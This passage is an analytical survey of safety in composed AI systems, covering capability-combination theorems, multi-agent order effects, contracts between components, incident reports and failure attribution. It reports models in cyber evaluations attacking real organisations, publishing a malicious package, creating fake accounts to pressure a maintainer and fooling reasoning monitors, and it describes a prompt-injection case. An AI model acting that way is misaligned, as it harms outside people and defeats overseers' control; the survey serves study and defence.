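In the loan assistant, u₁ could stand for reading any applicant's file, u₂ for sending a letter to any address, and f for disclosing one applicant's file to another. Neither tool can disclose a file alone, because one can't send and the other can't read. C's engineers could therefore approve each tool separately and still build a system that leaks. Such a leak requires a rule with two or more preconditions. If every rule had a single precondition, some part could already reach anything the combined set could. People have also misused combinations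 of models that were each safe alone.

Adding capabilities never takes any away, so every subset of a safe set is safe. A group of agents is therefore unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a *minimal unsafe set*, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one member. In the example, the minimal unsafe sets are {u₁, u₂} and {f}.

Computing a closure is fast, taking time roughly proportional to the total size of the rules. Detecting whether any capability depends on a joint rule is P-complete, which means that one computer can do it quickly, but sharing the work among many computers probably can't make it much faster. Spera also states that testing whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast method. That can't be right unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. To test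 a set of ten capabilities, it is enough to compute the closure of the whole set and of the ten sets that each leave out one member. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets, however, can take exponentially long. If a forbidden result needs one capability from each of 20 pairs, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets, even though 41 rules can describe the situation.

Spera proposes a *safe audit surface*, a map of what a system can do and could safely come to do. It lists the capabilities that the system already reaches through joint rules, the single additions that would safely complete another rule, and the additions that would expand the closure most. Spera claims that every capability the system could safely acquire is on the map or follows from something on it. But the proof assumes that any safe first addition completes some rule. Suppose capability c needs both a and b, and the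 system has neither. Adding a alone completes no rule, so the list of single additions can omit both a and b, even though c is two safe steps away. The map could still be useful, but it may be incomplete. Spera also claims that additions bring diminishing returns, but the paper's own counterexample contradicts this, because u₂ adds one capability to an empty set and two to a set that already contains u₁.

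None of these errors affects the central theorem, but it is a modest result. Spera calls the counterexample intentionally simple and acknowledges that security researchers have studied similar combinations of privileges for decades. Spera also works for a software vendor, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the methods, which creates a commercial interest in persuading builders that they need such checks. The theorem rules out approving a system by checking its components one at a time, but builders can still check the whole set, which the closure computation does quickly.

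The hard part is writing the rules. An engineer who had never thought of the leak would not have written the rule that exposes it. And the loan assistant's wrong refusal involved no forbidden capability, since the system did what its builders intended but applied an outdated policy.

Spera examined 900 recorded tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a joint dependency, meaning at least one step needed several earlier capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench, where a program inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% in TaskBench, which comes with labels. So the structure that the theorem requires is common, at least in benchmarks. These figures don't measure how often it leads to harm, because they also count harmless cases, such as booking a flight after finding a price and checking the visa rules.

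### Four reviewers in 24 orders

In Spera's model, only the set of components matters. When language models read one another's output, their order can matter too. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on loan decisions. They generated 5,760 synthetic applications, covering every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four visa statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. In each run, one model played four roles: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager.

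In the sequential design, each role saw the application and everything earlier roles had written, and the last role made the decision. There are 24 possible orders for the four roles. In the parallel design, the roles worked separately, and another call to the model, the judge, combined their recommendations. These figures come from the full results in the paper's appendix because the main text gives narrower ranges in places.

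| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Approval rate in parallel design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | Not reported |

With the smallest model, the order alone determined whether the system approved about a third of the applications or nearly all of them. Approval rates tended to be lowest when the risk manager went first.

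The parallel design has no order to vary. With the smallest model, it approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and 100% of the others. Approving nearly everyone narrows the gaps between groups, so such a system could pass a fairness test while being useless to a lender. With the 70B model, the parallel design still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with low credit scores and 90% of those with high ones.

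Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents interact and that larger models make the problems worse. They have good evidence for the first claim, but much of their data contradicts the second. With the larger Llama model, the range across orders was 21.7 points, down from 59.0 with the smaller one, and the parallel design no longer approved almost everyone. The models all came out in 2024 and are small or old by current standards, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's products.

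Bajaj and colleagues also found that agents built on the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an error, while agents built on the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. They infer that the later agents deferred to the first one. Agreement alone can't establish this, because four copies of a model might agree almost as often without seeing one another's answers, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed in the parallel design. The range across orders can't establish it alone either, because the last role decides, and a risk manager may be stricter than a consumer advocate.

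Together, however, the two findings show that earlier answers influenced later ones. If the four agents nearly always agreed, each role approved about as many applications in any given order as the whole system did. But the system's approval rate varied by 21.7 points between orders, so at least some roles must have approved many more applications in some orders than in others. The only thing that had changed for them was what they had read first. This doesn't show that larger models are easier to influence, or that an agent was deferring to another agent.

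*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separates the effect of a speaker from the effect of the text itself. Six small open models answered a question, read six lines asserting a wrong answer, and answered again. When the lines had no named speaker, the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%. When the wrong answer was presented as a retrieved reference, the figure was 80.4%. Hiding the names of earlier reviewers would therefore probably do little to keep a later one independent. Withholding their verdicts until the later reviewer has reached its own would be better.

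*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) includes the independent baseline that the loan experiment lacks. The researchers adapted a well-known study of human music listeners and tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and others could not.

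For all 13 models, recommendations drifted from what the same model preferred when its agents chose independently, but more capable models drifted less. When the list showed the most popular songs first, the rank correlation between a model's drift and its score on a general index of ability was −0.85. This is strong evidence against the claim that scale makes the problem worse.

However, better models did not reliably correct a bad start. In the original study, listeners could see earlier choices in 16 runs, and in 15 of these, popularity moved closer to listeners' independent preferences in the second half. The models showed no such consistent movement. These results may not carry over to loan decisions, because recommending songs has no right answer and each run used copies of a single model. But they suggest that order would affect a product built on a newer model less, though it would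 still have some effect.

### Contracts between components

Engineers have a way of combining components that avoids relying on a bare label such as "safe". An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give the example of an agent that issues refunds. It assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and it guarantees that no refund exceeds the authorised limit. Let A be the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds and G the set in which the guarantee holds. The component meets its contract if all its behaviours lie in

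G ∪ Ā

where Ā contains every behaviour outside A. If the policy service supplies a false limit, the agent may issue too large a refund without breaking its contract. Two components fit together when what one guarantees is enough to satisfy what the other assumes.

In the leak example above, the file-reading tool's contract could include the assumption that no other component sends the tool's output outside the bank. The letter-sending tool violates that assumption, so an engineer comparing the two contracts would see the conflict before launch. Spera's theorem still holds, but the separate approvals would include the information needed to judge the combination.

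Xiao and colleagues enforce each contract by converting it into a small program that inspects every tool call in turn and blocks any call that would permanently break the contract. The program contains no language model, so it always gives the same result for the same record. It can check only conditions that engineers can write as exact tests, such as which tool the agent called, with what amount and after which approval.

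Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require the agent to submit a formal proof with every tool call, showing that the call respects the agreed limits, such as a travel budget of 2,000 euros. A checking program runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy, even if finding one is hard. Under their assumptions about the tools and the checker, the limits hold even if the agent is malicious.

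Ciliberto and colleagues also work out when proofs about separate modules still hold for the combined system. Each module needs a description of what its operations change and what else can change while it waits. For instance, a merchant may charge a customer for an earlier purchase during a hotel booking. The payment module's guarantee still holds if its description allows for such charges while it waits. If the combined modules can cause a change that their descriptions exclude, engineers have to revise the descriptions or verify the interacting parts together.

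Some requirements, such as a hotel being suitable for a family, have no formula. For these, the parties agree in advance on a model and prompt, and treat the model's rating as the truth. The proof then establishes that the model rated the hotel at least 7 out of 10, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that rating.

For components that can't be certain to keep a guarantee, engineers can use probabilities. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines the probability of meeting a contract as the chance that a randomly drawn run satisfies the statement "if A, then G". Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, combine such figures for an agent with three layers of checks. If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

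Pr(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Three layers that each work 99% of the time will therefore all work together at least 97% of the time, however their failures are related. If the layers share a language model, they may fail on the same inputs, and the true figure could be well above 97%. Claiming a higher figure requires measuring how often the layers fail together, or how often each one works when the earlier ones have worked.

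Those measurements are hard to get and go out of date. Bensalem and colleagues point out that every change of model requires new estimates, and that standard statistical methods assume independent samples, whereas each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps. They also leave multi-agent systems as an open problem, because one agent can mislead another through messages that contain no openly malicious instruction.

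In the loan assistant, the search index's contract could include the assumption that D's document store marks withdrawn policies and the guarantee that every passage the index returns is in force. D's store did mark them, but C's March rebuild dropped the mark, so the index broke its guarantee. A's model kept its own contract, which could include the assumption that the model had the current rule. A line of code that rejected any passage not marked as in force would have prevented the refusal, but C would have had to realise beforehand that the mark mattered.

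## What goes wrong in deployed systems, and what contains it?

Contracts and tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to write down, and deployed systems also fail in ways nobody foresaw. One way to sort these failures is by where the fault arises. It may lie inside a component, at the interface between two components, in the *configuration* (the settings and connections the operators chose), or in the surroundings (the people, websites and other systems outside the product). A system that used to work may also fail because some part of it has changed. Serious failures often involve several of these faults, so investigators must work out how much each contributed.

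### A simulation with a real network

The clearest configuration failure of 2026 happened in tests rather than in a commercial product, but a test environment is also a composed system, with a model, prompts, tools and a network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while trying to solve exercises. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. One partner company had built all the exercises, in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

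Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

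All these exercises had the same set-up faults. The network was open, and the prompts made a false statement about it and set no limits on where the model could look. Nobody was watching the runs in real time. Anthropic had also left out the safeguards it ships with its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

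By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote. It now found two kinds of misaligned conduct. A model showed *biased reasoning* when it read evidence selectively to justify what it was doing, and *recklessness* when it was ready to keep pursuing the task even though this could cause harm.

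| Model | What else in the set-up contributed | What Anthropic judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | It recognised the company as real but assumed, almost without question, that it was a permitted target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise named a package that did not exist on the real registry | It disregarded strong evidence that the registry was real |
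| Internal research model | The model could not reach its intended target | It tested whether the network was real but misread the results |

The research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually carried on attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic used the same method, *resampling*, on Mythos 5. Researchers edited the evidence in front of the model and restarted the run from a chosen point. Stronger hints that the network was real made Mythos 5 acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. This is good evidence of recklessness, but the evidence of bias is weaker. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown single tool outputs from the run, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. However, those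 copies did not see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access, so part of the difference may come from the prompt.

A sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do. A more cautious model would also have prevented the PyPI attack, even with the network open, so it makes sense to fix both the network and the model.

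Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to the evaluation set-up. Before every evaluation, testers now have to verify that the environment is sealed and that the exercise can be solved, since models are more likely to stray when it can't. Every prompt has to state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has misconfigured the network, the factual claim is false and may mislead the model, but the instruction still applies. Opus 4.7 would probably have benefited, because it attacked much less often in reruns that included clues that the attack was unauthorised.

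### A fault inside the model

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, saw similar behaviour in July 2026 under different conditions. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, according to its *Incident Report*. It ran its exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise, and nine of those were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the exercise had no solution within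 its scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code. They condensed the history into a summary, as engineers routinely do in long runs, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate queries, they asked it directly whether the attack would do harm.

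After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers rightly find these remaining attacks concerning, but the prohibition was far more effective than adding evidence.

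The fault here lies inside a component, but a component test could easily miss it. A buyer who asked Mythos 5 whether such an attack was acceptable would often have received the right answer. Six of the seven models compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often noted that it might be in a test. All such replays have this weakness, since a model that recognises the simulation may act differently in real use.

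The main remedy for a fault inside a model is training, which only the provider can do. Anthropic found that more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, although it could not identify a single root cause. In Anthropic's own replication of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still too high to connect a model to an open network and rely on its judgement.

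### What the open network contained

UK AISI had deliberately opened the network so that agents could download tools, but its understanding of the surroundings was out of date. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

A public website also connected runs that were meant to be separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. A diagram of the components would show each run in its own sandbox, an environment isolated from UK AISI's other systems, but not that a public website could carry messages between sandboxes.

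UK AISI noticed the problem because general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring of runs in progress. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. But the open network made the tests realistic, so a tester who closes it may learn less about what an attacker could do.

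### When text from outside becomes a command

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of text. Database software can send a command and its data separately, so that nothing in the data can run as a command, but a language model has no equally firm boundary. If a document contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may carry it out. Engineers call the deliberate use of this weakness *prompt injection*.

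In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026), the South Korean lawyer 이광욱 (Lee Kwang-wook) describes an assistant summarising a client's document that contains a hidden sentence telling it to send the customer list elsewhere. If the assistant can only write summaries, the worst it can do is write a bad one, but if it can also search files and send email, it may leak the list. The loan assistant would face the same risk if C let applicants upload letters from their employers.

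In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's investigation. In September, an engineer downloaded a malicious file during a fake job interview. On 20 October, the hackers moved from that engineer's computer to two others. By 29 October they had reached the company's wallet tools, and they used stolen credentials to start the transfers. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of five techniques, which supports a narrower conclusion than the one often drawn from the case, that attackers can turn a company's AI against it.

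Commentators disagree about how much that tool mattered. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hackers used it to help reach the two further computers. Segal considers this the only new element and says no other step required a model. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, instead blames employees' "vibe coding", or writing software by describing it to an AI. The exchange's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said AI was making hacking much easier, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) treats as blaming AI for the theft.

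Segal's account fits the known sequence best. Zhao's remark concerns attackers' use of AI rather than a company's own tool. An engineer picked up malware in June while trying to install an AI coding tool, which gave the hackers information about the team, but Binance replaced the device. The compromise that led to the theft began with the interview. Binance has not explained how the hackers took over the internal tool. They may have used prompt injection, but they were also able to replace legitimate software on the first computer with malicious versions, which would have made prompt injection unnecessary. The investigation also does not establish whether the hackers would have failed without the tool.

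The practical lesson is therefore more about permissions than models. Segal also lists an "over-broad deployment permission" among the conventional weaknesses, and Binance admits that it lost valuable time during the attack working out how to revoke access. A company can prepare that procedure in advance, whatever kind of software attackers might take over.

### Eleven days of healthy dashboards

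Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, slides from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, describe a retrieval pipeline that got worse without any visible error. Its F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59, and for 11 days nobody noticed, because every component passed its health checks. F1 combines precision P, the share of returned items that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct items that the system returns:

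F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Paul and Nandy report a fault that began when a rebuild of the search index changed how the software normalised the vectors. This shifted the similarity scores and filled the prompt with irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote confident but wrong answers from them.

A likely mechanism involves vector length. Many search tools scale every vector to length 1 because the dot product q · d then equals the cosine and takes less work to compute. Without the scaling, the dot product also grows with the length of d. For a query of length 1, a relevant passage with a cosine of 0.9 and length 1 scores 0.9, while an irrelevant one with a cosine of 0.5 and length 2 scores 1.0 and ranks higher. The dashboards still look healthy, as they do after a rebuild with the wrong embedding model.

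It is unclear whether this happened in a real deployment. Paul and Nandy present the case as something that happened, and they say they analysed 150 production incidents from open-source projects and anonymised companies. But they don't name the pipeline or its operator. They also ran experiments in which they deliberately broke a six-component system, and they don't say whether the case came from the incidents or the experiments. It is best treated as a plausible example. The loan assistant's March rebuild is an invented example of the same kind.

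Providers can cause a similar decline in a product that the integrator hasn't touched. They may update a model without changing its name, as in the earlier example of GPT-4's falling accuracy on prime numbers. A provider that keeps retraining a router, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's, may send the same request to a different model next month. When a provider retires a model, every customer has to move to another by the provider's deadline.

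### Fixing versions and testing the whole

The usual defence is to *pin* versions, which means requesting an exact, dated release rather than whatever is current. Pinning lets engineers choose when to change versions and go back to an earlier one. But it protects only the components they pin, so pinning the language model would not have helped in Paul and Nandy's example, where the index changed. The index build, embedding model, prompts and settings also need recorded versions.

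Pinning also preserves a component's faults. A tester who had stayed with Mythos 5 would have kept using a model that took harmful actions in about 80% of Anthropic's replications, while newer models did so in about 30%. Providers also withdraw old versions, so pinning only postpones the work of adapting to a new model.

Engineers can use an *end-to-end regression test* to decide whether a new version is safe to adopt. They keep a fixed set of cases with known good outcomes and run the whole system on them after every change. Since a provider may change a model without notice, it also makes sense to run the test on a schedule. A daily run could have cut the 11 days to one.

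The cost depends on how small a decline the engineers want to detect. Suppose a system passes a share p₁ of n cases before a change and a share p₂ of n fresh cases afterwards. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far it would typically vary by chance, is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

With 100 test cases, a fall in the pass rate from 82% to 59% has a standard error of about 6 points. The fall is nearly four times that, so the test would almost certainly reveal it. A fall from 82% to 80% would need about 3,100 cases just to be twice its standard error. Using the same cases before and after usually reduces the number needed, because easy and hard cases then affect both results alike. Even so, a small test set detects large falls but misses small, gradual ones, which may matter to a bank if they affect one group of applicants.

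Checks at interfaces take fewer resources to run because they process one exchange at a time. Paul and Nandy compared incidents in deployments with various protective measures to similar incidents in deployments without them.

| Measure | What it does | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Typed interface | Rejects data in the wrong format | 92% |
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a component that keeps failing | 89% |
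| Semantic validator | Checks whether the content suits the next step | 81% |
| Output quality gate | Checks the answer before release | 73% |
| Component isolation | Keeps one component's failure from affecting others | 64% |

These percentages don't provide a ranking of the measures, because some refer to failures that spread and others to silent declines in quality. Paul and Nandy also report that any single measure shortened the average time to recovery by at most 40%, whereas three or more together shortened it by 71%. Teams that install three or more measures are probably more careful in other ways, so the measures may not account for the whole improvement. The slides don't include the costs of the measures.

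Typed interfaces, the best-scoring measure, might not have caught the error in the paper's opening example. A vector of the wrong length is still a list of numbers in the right format, so the interface would have rejected it only if an engineer had made unit length part of the type.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

Permissions limit the damage from bad behaviour that tests and validators miss. The principle of *minimal permissions* is to give each component only the access its task requires. Lee recommends separating the right to read from the right to change, and the right to draft from the right to send. Lee argues that telling the assistant in its prompt not to follow outside instructions is not enough, so the system itself should restrict which files the assistant can open and where it can send them. C could let the loan assistant open only the current application and send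 letters only to the address in the bank's records. An applicant who had just moved would then need a human clerk, and handling such exceptions is the main running cost of minimal permissions.

C could go further and restrict which data may reach which tool. One model call, with no access to tools, would read the applicant's documents and return only a few fields, such as monthly income and job start date. Ordinary code would check that the first was a number and the second a date. The component that sends letters would never receive the documents' text, so instructions hidden in a payslip could not reach it. The payslip could still contain a false income, and this design would not detect it. The model that weighs the application would also no longer receive useful information such as an applicant's written explanation of a gap in employment.

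Tightening permissions across a whole company takes a lot of staff time away from other work. From April 2026, Anthropic reduced standing access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and isolated more of its workloads. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. But it overlooked test environments run by partners, where the incidents disclosed in July took place.

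Monitors are easier to add, and Anthropic tested several against its three main incidents. Its new real-time blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three attacks, and the filters that screen autonomous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. Anthropic built some of these monitors after the incidents, so they may do less well on failures nobody has seen yet.

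Monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack. They accepted the model's written claim that its environment was simulated. Blocking the network connection would have stopped the upload regardless of what the model wrote.

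## Can a failure be traced to one component?

After a failure, engineers have to decide what to repair, and the companies that supplied the components may disagree about whose component caused it. *Failure attribution* is the task of identifying which component, at which step, caused a failed run. Reading the trace until something looks wrong is seldom enough, because a long run usually contains several mistakes. The system may have recovered from some, and others only repeat an earlier error.

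### Two definitions of the decisive step

The usual definition rests on an imagined repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) restate it more simply in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Let τ be a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results when someone corrects the action at step t and lets the system carry on from there. Step t of a failed run is *decisive* if

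Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

A run can have several decisive steps, and the root cause is the earliest of them:

t\* = min {t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0}

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which introduces the TraceElephant benchmark, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the failure step differently, as the earliest step from which every feasible continuation fails. Suppose an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch such errors misses it. The run could still have succeeded until the verifier missed the error, so they attribute the failure to the verifier.

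The two definitions can point to different companies. Suppose C has bought a policy checker from B for the loan assistant. The checker compares the rule behind each draft letter with the bank's list of current policies. If the two don't match, it should send the case back with the right rule. A woman who has been in her job for eighteen months applies for a loan, and the run goes as follows.

| Step | What happens | Would correcting this step save the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
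|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C's code fetches a good credit score | Nothing to correct | Yes |
| 2 | C's index returns the withdrawn two-year rule | Yes | Yes, if the checker objects |
| 3 | A's model applies that rule and drafts a refusal | Nothing to correct, as it had no other rule | Yes, if the checker objects |
| 4 | B's checker approves the draft | Yes | No |
| 5 | C's code sends the letter | Nothing to correct | No |

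Steps 2 and 4 are both decisive. Under the first definition, the root cause is the earlier step, step 2, so the fault lies with C's index. Under the second, the fault lies with B's checker, because failure became inevitable only at step 4.

Each answer has some merit. C presumably bought the checker because it knew that searches sometimes return the wrong policy, and a safeguard that misses the error it exists to catch has failed. But if the last safeguard always gets the blame, the supplier of a carelessly made component can escape it whenever someone downstream has promised to check. The second definition also requires people to agree beforehand on who checks what. Taken literally, it hardly works for language models, because they choose their words partly at random and so nearly always have some small chance of recovering. In practice, the people who label runs have to judge which recoveries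 the system's design called for.

It makes sense for C's engineers to repair both parts. But neither definition would lead them to the original fault, because it arose in the March rebuild, before this run began, and no step in the trace records it.

### What a fair replay requires

Both definitions concern what would have happened, but researchers usually settle this by judgement. Experts labelled Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. To support a causal claim, an investigator should restore the system to the state it was in, change only the suspected cause, and let the system continue.

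Restoring the state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a simulated environment at 24 points and restarted from them, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always behaved alike, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 matched. Comparing two restored copies with each other is therefore a poor way to check a replay. The departures never changed the final result in this test, so it doesn't show that existing diagnoses are wrong.

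C would have more trouble than this. It could restore the March index, but the credit bureau's data may have changed, and A's hosted model may answer the same prompt differently.

Another problem is that a failed run may succeed on a second try without any repair. *MASIF* (2026) compares replays in which another model had corrected a suspect step with replays that changed nothing. In four of seven configurations, the correction rescued substantially more failed runs. In a configuration for solving maths problems, however, restarting alone rescued 42.1% of failed runs, and the correction brought no clear further benefit. An engineer who tried a repair there and saw the run succeed could easily have credited the repair, even though the run might have succeeded without it.

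Canale and Soulis (2026) deal with this in *ReplayRCA* by borrowing the idea of a placebo from medicine. A model reads a failed run, picks a step t and proposes a replacement action a′. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action a. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

score = (successes after a′)/5 − (successes after a)/5

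If four of five runs succeed with the replacement and two of five succeed without it, the diagnosis scores 40 percentage points rather than 80. Canale and Soulis also check that the replay reproduces every earlier observation exactly, which they can do because their simulated back office contains nothing random. A correction can score well without being at the earliest cause, as long as it works. In the loan run, a correction at the checker could score as high as one at the index.

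### How often people and models find the step

Tracing a failure to one step by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which each agent is a component with its own role. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

Language models did badly at the same task in 2025. The best method for naming the responsible agent, showing GPT-4o the whole log, was right in 53.5% of runs. The best method for finding the step, showing it the log one step at a time, was right in 14.2%. On the short runs, a random guess at the step would have been right 19% of the time, more often than GPT-4o was when it saw the whole log.

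Those scores are now out of date. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on runs from the same benchmark. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Component, short runs | Step, short runs | Component, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
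| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The newer models find the step at fault in about half of the short runs and a third of the long ones. In a long run the same component acts many times, so a model can name the right component and still miss the step. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the best and worst step scores on long runs differ by only four runs. That difference is too small to rank the models reliably, but the improvement since 2025 is clear.

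Even so, a method that misses the faulty step in half of short runs can't settle a dispute about a single loan. It may be more useful for deciding where to spend engineering time. When Zhang and colleagues added up the results over all the runs of one system, each of their three methods agreed with the experts about which agent caused the most failures, even though the methods were wrong about most individual steps.

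Failures are hard to trace partly because information is missing. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it received, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. Their own benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems and includes each component's inputs, as well as *metadata* such as the task, the configuration and a description of the system's architecture. They also supply the running system, so that a model diagnosing a failure can test possible causes. The figures below are for GPT-4o working as an agent that could look up any part of the trace.

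| What the diagnosing model could use | Component | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Going from outputs alone to the full trace raised accuracy on the step by more than three quarters. GPT-4o is an old model and the exact figures will have dated, but a better model can't recover information that nobody recorded. If C had logged only what A's model wrote, an investigator would see a model refusing an applicant whom the bank's policy allows, and would probably blame the model. The full prompt would show that the two-year rule had come from the search. (Whether one company holds all of these records is a separate difficulty.)

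Replay added only three points for identifying the step and under one for the component, but this was a weak form of replay. The diagnosing model proposed up to three suspects, altered the input at each suspected step, and watched only the next three steps. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction might not save the run. The test could therefore confirm that a correction helped over those steps, but not that the suspected step was decisive.

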